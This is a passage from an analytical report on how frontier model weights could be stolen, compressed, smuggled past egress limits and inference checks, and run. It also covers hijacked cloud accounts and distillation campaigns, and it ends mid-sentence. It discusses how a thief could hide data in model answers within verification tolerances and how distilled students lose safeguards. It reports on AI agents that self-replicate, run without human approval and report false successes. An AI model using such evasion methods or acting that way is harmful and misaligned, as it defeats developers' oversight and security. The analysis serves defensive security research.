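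The exam score understates the damage. When the repaired model predicted ordinary web text, it gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter, its exam score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it lost 5 points. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the difference.

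They also claim that weights can be compressed up to 100-fold, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They shrank Llama-3-70B about 160-fold and could still reconstruct its weights with little error. However, they did not fully test how well the resulting model worked, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee small errors in the answers. Larger models seemed easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal, but they did not test any model close to frontier size.

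If a one-trillion-parameter model compressed as well as Qwen2-1.5B, its file would shrink from 1 TB to 144 GB. At 10 Mbit/s, the transfer would take 32 hours instead of 9.3 days.

#### From months to days

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft from a service like ChatGPT would take. In their scenario, the attacker has taken over a server that answers customers and can read the weights on it, but can't enter the building. The company limits outgoing traffic to what its customers need and inspects it, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data in what look like ordinary answers. The attacker can use at most about one part in 5,000 of the outgoing data for this.

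The model in this estimate has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. Brown and colleagues assume 32-fold compression, a little more than they achieved in any test of a working model. With the attacker's share of the traffic at its maximum, their formula gives these times:

| What an average customer receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
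| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The second row shows the fall from months to days that Brown and colleagues emphasise. But the kind of output affects the theft time more than compression does. Adding a single image to each customer's daily text makes the theft about fifty times faster, so a company that sells speech and video has much more trouble protecting its weights with a limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce the final audio and video, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the weights.

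How much compression improves the thief's chances depends on how likely the company is to catch them. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 89% to 99.6% for the service with images, where the theft takes 118 days without compression, and from 0.25% to 83% for the text-only service. If the chance of detection were 5% per day, compression would raise the thief's chance for the service with images from 0.2% to 83%, about as much as it does for the text-only service at 0.1%.

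These are order-of-magnitude estimates, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates assume a fixed daily chance of detection, although an attacker who moves more data is presumably easier to spot. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights, which would have to happen on the victim's machines before the transfer and might itself expose the theft.

#### Changing the weights to protect them

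Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the model. In the first, they trained a model so that its weights had fewer regularities for compression to exploit. This made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress. A theft that takes 3.7 days would then take at most 4.1 days, so the defence is hardly worth using.

Another defence keeps changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same. A thief who copies the file piece by piece over several weeks would end up with pieces that don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo these changes and showed that it took little computation on one layer of a small model. Recovering a whole model proved much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down, but a company couldn't rely on it.

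The researchers were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which are tiny changes to the weights that together encode a hidden label, such as when and where the company made that copy. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the company can read the label to identify which copy the thief took. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

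That is only about a thousandth of the training they used to repair a compressed model, so it is unclear whether a watermark would survive the theft their paper describes. They also did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark does not prevent theft, and the company can read it only after obtaining the stolen file. That would be easy after a public leak like LLaMA's, but it might never happen if a government kept the weights to itself.

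### Checking that the answers are genuine

If a thief has to hide stolen data in a model's ordinary answers, the company could check whether the model would have given those answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

A model selects each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should be able to reproduce the answer. In the proposed system, the company records all three along with each answer it sends. A separate, well-protected server repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers and looks for tokens the model was unlikely to have produced.

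The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and this occasionally changes which token the model picks. When Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers still diverged at about 5% of points. The checker has to tolerate these differences, so a careful thief could still hide a little data among them.

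The researchers calculated the most that could get through. On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models they tested, it was less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. This slows a theft down at least 200-fold:

1 day ÷ 0.005 = 200 days

Taking out a terabyte would therefore require more than six months instead of a day. By then, open-weight models would probably have caught up, and the stolen model would have lost most of its advantage.

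This calculation assumes the weights cannot be compressed. If a thief could shrink the terabyte to 144 GB, as the Qwen2-1.5B result suggests, the 200 days would fall to about 29. That is still a long time to go unnoticed, but a frontier model would be well worth having even a month later. The 0.5% figure also comes from ordinary user questions, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find questions whose answers leave more room for hidden data.

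#### What checking would cost

Checking an answer costs the company less than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of producing them one by one. The company also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99. The company would probably want to catch many more than one before it acted, and a random sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least a hundred.

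Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the extra cost would be minimal, but they haven't measured it on a working commercial service. False alarms could cost more. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. A service that checks a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Staff could not investigate each alarm at either rate, so the company would have to watch for patterns across many answers.

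#### What it leaves open

The guarantee assumes that there are no side channels, so data can leave only in the content of the answers. A real attacker might signal through the timing of answers, or copy the weights from a backup or a developer's computer. The company must also be able to trust the checking server and the records, and the thief must not be able to influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. An intruder who had taken over the whole network might break several of these assumptions at once, which is why Rinberg and colleagues recommend isolating the checker. They say that their system can't protect weights by itself. It detects suspicious answers, and somebody then has to stop them.

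### What AI help could change

None of these studies measured how much AI helps at this stage, so any estimate has to be inferred from which parts of the problem require expertise.

AI assistance could help a thief compress the weights. Reducing a model to about one bit per parameter and then repairing it takes machine learning knowledge that most hackers presumably lack. But the idea is published, and a coding agent could probably help a competent programmer implement it. If the Qwen2-1.5B result holds for much larger models, even an assistant that handled the compression perfectly would make a terabyte transfer only about seven times as fast. That could determine whether the theft succeeds if the company takes a week to notice, but it wouldn't help if the data centre lets out only 10 GB before someone intervenes, because the compressed file would still be about 14 times that size.

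AI might help more with finding a way around the limit, such as a forgotten exception or a copy of the weights on a less guarded machine. Agents have improved quickly at this kind of ordinary hacking, but Irregular's tests showed almost no recent progress at staying unnoticed for days. An agent can keep a slow transfer going for months, though this gives the defender more time to detect it.

Anyone who has reached the weights must already have considerable skill, a capable agent or an insider's access. They need hardly any more help to copy the file if the company has no egress limit, and lack of expertise is no longer the obstacle if a strict limit covers every route. AI help with the transfer therefore matters mainly at companies in between, whose limits are loose enough for a compressed file to get out before anyone reacts. Anthropic's description of its controls in 2025 suggests that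 it was then in this middle range.

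## Can a thief run a stolen model?

A thief who has copied a model's weights has a very large file of numbers. To get answers from it, the thief also needs the model's architecture, software that can serve the model (run it so that it answers requests), hardware with enough memory, and people who can keep it all working. Getting the hardware mostly takes money and access. The rest largely takes expertise, which an AI assistant might help provide.

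### Weights without the code

In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, somebody asked whether thieves could reconstruct an unreleased frontier model from its weights alone or would end up with an "inferior bizarro model".

One reply pointed out that a weight file lists the model's tensors (blocks of numbers, each belonging to some part of a layer) with their sizes and usually their names. The file may not specify the activation function, a simple formula that each layer applies to its results. The commenter thought a thief could quickly find the right function if the model used a standard one throughout, but that a frontier model has too many tensors for anyone to work out its whole design by trial and error.

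Most published language models repeat nearly the same layer many times, which makes their designs much easier to infer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and there are three plausible activation functions. There are only three possibilities to test if all the layers use the same function, but if each layer could use a different one, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is more than any computer could test.

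Another commenter guessed that rebuilding a working model from a list of named tensors would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, mostly spent reinventing the developer's algorithms. The commenter gave no calculation, and at the upper end the work would be impossible in practice. The range is so wide because the effort depends heavily on how many unpublished ideas the architecture contains. The commenter recalled that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing the design and a faulty implementation to start from.

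The same commenter thought the scenario unrealistic, because thieves who could take the weights could probably take important parts of the code too. A further reply agreed, and added that the architecture would then not be too hard to work out.

There is some evidence that thieves can take code as well as models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google saw several extortion attempts in the second quarter of 2026 in which the stolen material included models, source code, prompts and related research. The victims were companies in fields such as technology, healthcare and media, and Google did not say that any of them was a frontier developer. But Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's internal code, though there is no sign that they came close to accessing its weights. An egress limit would also do little to prevent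 code theft, because code is so much smaller than weights.

Whether a thief also gets the code that runs the model probably depends on where they found the weights. A server that handles customer requests must have that code, while a backup might contain only the weights. The code may also be written for hardware the thief doesn't have. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models on chips it designed, so a thief with Nvidia chips would have to rewrite part of the code.

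### Know-how outside the file

Even with the architecture, a thief would lack much of what the developer knows about using the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide that knowledge into techniques for training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it. The weights already incorporate the results of the first two, but many of the techniques for running the model exist only in the developer's software, documents and staff. These include ways to make the model faster and cheaper to run, and the software that lets it work as an agent.

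Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless write that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" without further research. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of millions of person-years unless the two concern different cases. RAND's description seems reasonable for a model with a familiar design, or one stolen together with its code, but "immediate" is too strong for a model with a novel architecture that is stolen without its code.

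A thief who doesn't know how to run a model efficiently mostly has to spend more money. If the developer's engineers get four times as many answers from each chip, the thief needs four times as many chips for the same output. The added expense would ruin a business that sold access to the model, but an intelligence agency that wanted the model for a hundred analysts could afford the extra chips.

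The lack of agent software might be more serious, since a model that can use tools well can do much more, but free substitutes such as ARTEX exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap and simple enough for a small team. According to experts at RAND's workshop, some valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An intruder who reads employees' messages, as Cathedral's agents did at Anthropic, might pick up a few of these ideas.

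Weights are in one respect more useful to a weak attacker than know-how. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the data, computing power and engineers to carry it out, whereas someone who steals the weights only needs to run the model, because the training is already done.

### How much hardware it takes

Large models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's H200, a common one, has 141 GB of memory. Eight of them, the usual number in one machine, have

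8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

or about 1.13 TB. A one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1 TB of this, leaving 128 GB.

The remaining memory has to hold the model's working notes on every conversation. For each token, the model stores some intermediate results in every layer so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a common design,

memory per token = 2 × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

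where the 2 is there because the model stores two sets of results. With 60 layers, 1,024 numbers and 2 bytes each (invented but plausible values), a token takes up about 0.25 MB. The 128 GB could then hold some 520,000 tokens. That is enough for about five agents, each keeping track of 100,000 tokens of work, and slightly fewer once the serving software has taken its share. Some newer designs store much less per token and could support more.

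Rental prices vary with the provider, the contract and demand, so the table below uses a round figure of $4 per accelerator per hour. It lists the smallest number of accelerators whose combined memory exceeds the size of the file.

| Model | File size | Accelerators | Memory left over | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 4 | 64 GB | $11,520 |
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 8 | 128 GB | $23,040 |
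| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 10 | 10 GB | $28,800 |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 20 | 20 GB | $57,600 |

In practice, Kimi K3 would need more accelerators than this, because 10 or 20 GB leaves very little room for requests. It would also have to run across two or three machines, which takes more skill to set up than one.

At the assumed price, the eight accelerators cost $32 an hour. An amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could rent them for 31 hours and a lone professional with $10,000 for 13 days, if neither had spent anything on the theft. A crime syndicate's $1 million would last more than three and a half years. Switching the machine off when nobody was using it would make any of these budgets last longer. Hardware for one copy of the model is an obstacle for amateurs but a small expense for anyone at OC3 or above.

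Running many copies would cost far more. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board behind the July attack on Hugging Face. At five agents per machine, running that many at once would take 240 machines with a total of 1,920 accelerators, and would cost about $184,000 a day. The syndicate would run out of money within six days. This supports Banerjee's view that few thieves could use a stolen model on the same scale as its developer.

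#### Slower and cheaper

Someone with few accelerators could keep the model in a server's ordinary memory, which costs less but is slower to read. Reading speed limits how quickly a model can write for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory read per second ÷ memory read per token

If the server can read 400 GB per second, a model that used all 1 TB of its weights for every token would take at least 2.5 seconds per token, which is too slow for most purposes. But many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. If that part were 40 GB, the limit would be 10 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. A shortage of accelerators therefore restricts how much a thief can do with such a model, but may not stop them from running it.

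#### The price of compression

A thief who compressed the weights heavily to get them out also has to restore the model's performance. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, this took additional training, which needs far more memory than serving. Common methods that adjust every weight use about 16 bytes per parameter, because they also store the planned changes and some running averages. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 TB, which requires 114 accelerators instead of the eight needed for serving. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights need much less. Still, compression partly moves the thief's difficulty from the transfer, where time is short, to the hosting, where nobody at the victim company is watching.

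### Software that anyone can download

People who use open-weight models have to solve the same problems as a thief, apart from the theft itself, and they have done so in public. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on running models efficiently by managing the memory that conversations take up. The method's inventors released it in vLLM, a free serving program. Developers of open-weight models also have good reason to make them work with public software, since hardly anybody would use the models otherwise.

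A stolen model with a similar design could probably run on such software after modest changes. The software already does most of what would otherwise require expertise. AI can help an inexperienced user understand the documentation and fix errors, but the documentation is available without AI. AI therefore probably helps a competent programmer only a little, though it may help someone who has never administered a server more.

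The number of badly protected model servers suggests that running a model no longer takes much expertise. According to Help Net Security, Symantec found attackers searching for self-hosted model servers that were open to anyone by default. The owners of these servers had got a model running without setting a password. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from 680,000 in the first. These figures count attacks rather than servers, and many self-hosted models are probably far smaller than a terabyte. Large models that run across several machines are still harder to run.

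AI should make more difference when the architecture is unfamiliar. Someone then has to write parts of the serving software that no public program provides, working from incomplete information. This takes skill, and it also suits a coding agent quite well because the agent can test each attempt immediately. If the code gets the architecture badly wrong, the model usually produces nonsense, so the agent can detect the failure and try again.

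Smaller mistakes are harder to find. The first commenter in the forum thread observed that language models are "weirdly resilient" and might still work with the wrong activation function. A model with such a mistake might write fluently but reason worse than it should. If the developer sells access to the model, the thief can compare the stolen copy's answers with those of the official service, but this isn't possible for an unreleased model. Expertise is therefore likely to matter most for the models most worth stealing, and an agent would also find it hardest to check its own work on them.

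Existing tests don't quite measure how much an AI agent would help a novice run a stolen model. A good experiment would give novices a model with an unfamiliar design and no serving code, let half of them use an agent, and compare how well the model performed in each group's implementation.

### Can an agent set up a model by itself?

AISI tests whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves onto other machines. The success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. A thief hosting a stolen model needs many of the same things as a model copying itself: computing power, a working installation and a way to keep the model running.

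RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, tests whether AI models can obtain resources, copy weights, install a model or agent on new machines, and keep it there. The best models at the time could rent machines from cloud providers, but had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running reliably.

These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and AISI mostly tested the skills separately. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Success at these tasks also doesn't show that an agent could run a terabyte-sized model with an unpublished design. But the tests leave out the help a human could give. A criminal who already has a cloud account doesn't need an agent that can pass identity checks. Models have also become much better at long technical tasks since 2025, so reliability may be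 less of a problem now.

In one real intrusion, AI appears to have helped the attacker, but hardware was an obstacle. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) describes a November 2025 attack that the security company Sysdig analysed. The intruder gained administrator control of a victim's cloud account within eight minutes, used nine AI models through it, and then tried to start a powerful machine for AI work. Sysdig thinks an AI wrote some of the attack code, partly because of its detailed comments and thorough error handling.

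The intruder's request for a machine failed five times because the cloud provider had no capacity. The intruder settled for an older machine, whose eight accelerators have a total of 320 GB of memory. The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model would not fit, since they take up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter and 1,000 GB at 8 bits. The machine the intruder first requested has 640 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit version but not the 8-bit one.

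The script for setting up the machine also tried to download code from a repository that doesn't exist, probably because the AI had made it up. An experienced engineer would have noticed this quickly, and so might a later AI agent that checked its own work. Nothing in the account suggests that the intruder meant to run a stolen model, but someone who did would have faced the same shortage of machines, which better advice would not have solved.

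### Models on other people's machines

Attackers who lack the hardware to run a model can use someone else's. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked espionage group, which Google calls UNC6508, apparently installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victims paid for the computing, and no AI company could monitor what the group asked the model. The group had gone unnoticed in some earlier victims' networks for more than a year, long enough for a hidden model to be useful.

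This is the closest known parallel to hosting a stolen model, since the group had to run a weight file on machines it controlled. It is evidence that a skilled group can do so with a published model and public software. But the group was still learning. Gizmodo quotes Google as saying that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models that run locally.

UNC6508 may not be alone. LB.ua reports that both criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there, and compares this to earlier attackers using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. But mining can be spread over thousands of small machines that exchange little data, whereas a terabyte-sized model needs a few very large machines with fast connections between them. An attacker who controls a thousand office computers could mine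 cryptocurrency on them but would not have suitable hardware for a frontier model.

@IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes another of Google's cases, in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account with a key that a developer had accidentally published. SiliconANGLE dates the intrusion to April 2026. The intruder set up several AI services in the account, ran them on the victim's data and asked the cloud provider to raise the account's limit on RTX 6000 accelerators. Each accelerator has at most 96 GB of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least eleven.

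The request for a higher limit gave the provider a chance to notice the intruder. Ordinary accounts can't start dozens of large accelerators without approval, and a sudden request from a company that has never needed them looks odd. An intruder is harder to notice at a university or AI company, where large computing jobs are normal. Ticong makes this point about research institutions, which UNC6508 also attacks.

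Victims of hijacked cloud accounts can lose a lot of money before they notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) mentions fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $32 an hour for eight accelerators, $200,000 would pay for about 260 days. Some of these bills may have been for calls to commercial models rather than for rented hardware, but they show that a hijacked account can supply far more computing power than an amateur could afford. The Fireworks breaches showed that companies that rent out AI hardware are also targets.

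A hijacked server is a risky place to keep stolen weights, though. The thief would have to move a terabyte onto it, and the server's owner or cloud provider might find the file and keep a copy, which the developer could then check for a forensic watermark. A state that had spent a year stealing an unreleased model would be unlikely to take that risk, but a criminal with less to lose might.

### When stolen access is enough

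Most criminals who want a powerful model can use the developer's service through someone else's account, so they don't need the weights. The developer provides the architecture, software, hardware and staff.

LB.ua reports that criminals sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. An amateur with $1,000 could buy more than 160 months of access at that price, compared with 31 hours on eight rented accelerators. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, which suggests that providers block many of them. According to @IT, the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, so demand seems to be growing faster than supply.

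Symantec's decoy, which posed as an unprotected AI service, received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, which gives some idea of how many people are looking for free access. Most requests came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. One attacker's agent had instructions to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, at the expense of whoever owned the model. The figures are for attempts, not successes, and one attacker can use many addresses.

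Amazon found a campaign that financed itself this way. In November 2026, Moses described on Amazon's security blog the records that Amazon's decoys had captured from ARTEX agents over about a month. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents took keys for AI services from exposed applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to run the AI that searched for more keys.

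The agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached them all. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* adds that Amazon could not verify the agents' claimed successes outside its decoys. Some of those successes may not have happened, since other ARTEX agents reported cryptocurrency thefts that never took place. But the campaign must have had some working keys, or its agents would have stopped.

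These alternatives differ from stolen weights in what they offer and how long they last.

| Option | Quality of the model | Can its developer see the use? | Who pays for computing | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account or key for a closed model | The best on sale | Yes | The account's owner | The owner or the developer cancels access |
| Open-weight model on a hijacked server | Some months behind | No | The server's owner | The owner or cloud provider notices |
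| Open-weight model on rented hardware | Some months behind | No | The user | The user runs out of money, or the provider closes the account |
| Stolen weights on the thief's own hardware | Whatever the thief took, perhaps unreleased | No | The thief | Nobody can recall the copy, but it becomes outdated |

A stolen account leaves the model's safeguards in place, and the developer can study the requests and block the user. An open-weight model on a hijacked server avoids this supervision but is less capable. Someone can also combine the two, using the closed model for the harmless-looking parts of a job and the open one for the rest. Only stolen weights provide a frontier model without supervision, or a model that isn't on sale.

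This narrows the group for whom AI help with hosting could matter. Ordinary criminals have easier ways to get most of what they want. States that steal an unreleased model usually have engineers who can run it, although an unfamiliar architecture might still delay them by months, and AI could shorten that delay. That leaves small teams that want a frontier model without its safeguards, can pay for a few large machines, and lack experience serving models. An AI agent might replace one or two specialists for them. But they would need that help only after getting the weights, and a team that could steal the weights by hacking could probably learn to host the model.

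## Is copying a model through its public interface easier than stealing it?

A team that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to copy some of what the model does. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in because anyone with an account can ask for outputs. A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop it, because the company sells those outputs. But the result is a different model, which may be much weaker than the original.

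### How distillation works

The copier needs two models: a teacher, which is the model to copy, and a student, which learns from it. The work has four steps:

1. Gather prompts that call on the abilities the copier wants, such as programming problems.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Remove answers that are wrong or useless.
4. Train the student to give the remaining answers when it receives the same prompts.

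The training works much like pre-training, except that the text the student learns to predict is the teacher's answer. The training algorithm tries to reduce a number called the loss. For a prompt x and an answer of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's weights, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 10%, the token adds 2.3 to the sum. At 80% it adds only 0.22. Over many answers, the student becomes more and more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

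A copier who could see the probability the teacher gave each possible next word would learn more from each answer. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60% chance and another 30%. The saved answer contains only the word the teacher picked, so the copier would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the two percentages. Public interfaces usually show few of these probabilities or none. Someone who had stolen the weights could calculate all of them, so weight theft also makes distillation easier.

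### What the student learns

The student learns to imitate whatever the answers show, such as how to break down a problem or when to use a tool. It learns nothing directly about the teacher's architecture, and little about subjects the prompts didn't cover. Its size also limits how much it can store. A small student may pick up the teacher's style and still fail on problems unlike those in its training data.

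Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that the benefits spread more widely than this, because capturing a model's general reasoning improves the student on almost every task. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training answers contained little about either subject. This is plausible, since a student may already have the relevant knowledge from pre-training and only need to reason better with it. But Anthropic gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

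#### Why the safeguards can get lost

A frontier developer's safeguards include the model's learned tendency to refuse and separate filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Distillation doesn't copy the filters. The student model learns to refuse only if its training answers include refusals, and a copier who wants useful answers has good reason to remove those. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI also applies some safeguards to the answers users see, so a student trained on the model's hidden reasoning would lack them.

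Anthropic says its safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models, but whoever trains such a model can add refusals or keep those it had before distillation. If they publish the weights, other people can remove the refusals, as they do with other open-weight models.

#### Why the student may be cheaper to run

The student can be smaller than the teacher, and so cheaper to run. A student with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 GB at 8 bits per parameter and fits easily on a single accelerator, which costs $4 an hour at the price assumed earlier. A stolen model with a trillion parameters needs eight accelerators, which cost $32 an hour. A student as large as its teacher would cost about as much to run as the stolen model.

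### The campaigns American companies describe

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

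The exchange counts in Anthropic's September report are much larger. They cover different periods for different companies, so the last column of the table gives rough daily averages.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
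| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax, without giving counts. None of these figures shows how many exchanges ended up in a model's training data. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but doesn't say how many it used for training.

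The US National Security Agency (NSA), FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory, which the NSA's *News & Highlights* dates to 8 September. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and claims that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

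At the end of September, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the activity began on 1 July, and OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By the time OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July, it had linked about 15,000 users to the activity. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The 16,000 prompts are a thousandth of the number Anthropic reported in February, but OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted one pattern over two days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate.

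#### How good is the evidence?

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too soon to judge whether the model had been distilled from OpenAI's models. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

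China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the ministry's statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to that summary, the ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the second would be a better defence for a company that admitted distilling the models.

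Anthropic says it identified the companies by comparing network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its accusation against Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

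Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its February accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The advisory gives the accusations some support, though it is unclear how much the agencies relied on the same companies' data. Research from outside these companies may therefore be stronger evidence than another accusation from a competitor. The Stack reports that eight researchers from seven institutions found signs that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models, and that their work also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

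At least some Chinese companies have probably distilled American models on a large scale, since many accusers describe it and Anthropic's account is specific. How much distillation contributed to any particular model is far less certain. The advisory calls it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' approach, but establishing that would require knowing how well the same models would have done without the distilled data, not just how many requests were made.

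### Is it theft?

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes distillation as widely used across the industry. Developers distil their own large models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. Fortune (2026), reporting on Anthropic's February accusations, asked where "industry standard practice begins".

Anthropic calls distillation illicit when somebody extracts a model's abilities covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. It says the resellers that supply the access often use stolen cards, keys and login details, which would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers. The American agencies similarly acknowledge that some distillation is legitimate and object to the "malicious" kind.

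There is also a case against calling this copying theft. The developer still has its weights, and it sold the answers to any copiers who paid. On this view, the copier has breached a contract, the terms of service. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. A company that thinks it may train on other people's books without permission needs a reason why others may not train on its model's answers.

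The companies could reply that a model's answers can help somebody build a direct competitor, while novels and language models rarely replace each other. The authors who are suing would presumably dispute the second claim. Hidden reasoning is different because the developer never offered it for sale. Taking it through a flaw is closer to taking a trade secret than to misusing a purchase, even though OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database.

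None of the alleged conduct involved copying a weight file, but some of it also harmed people outside the dispute. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' conversations to Claude, including working passwords and surveillance records, probably without telling the customers.

### What copying takes

Distillation can be useful even when it is only partly completed, which gives it an advantage over weight theft that has little to do with skill. A distiller who collects half of the planned answers can still train a student model, though not as well, whereas a thief who gets half of the weight file usually can't run the model. A distiller who is blocked can also open new accounts and continue.

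Copying a model through its public interface mainly requires access to the model, a capable base model to train on its outputs, computing power for the training, and the ability to prepare good data.

#### Buying the answers

The cost of access depends on the price and length of the answers. Suppose that an average answer has 2,000 tokens and that the teacher costs $20 per million tokens. Sixteen million answers would then cost

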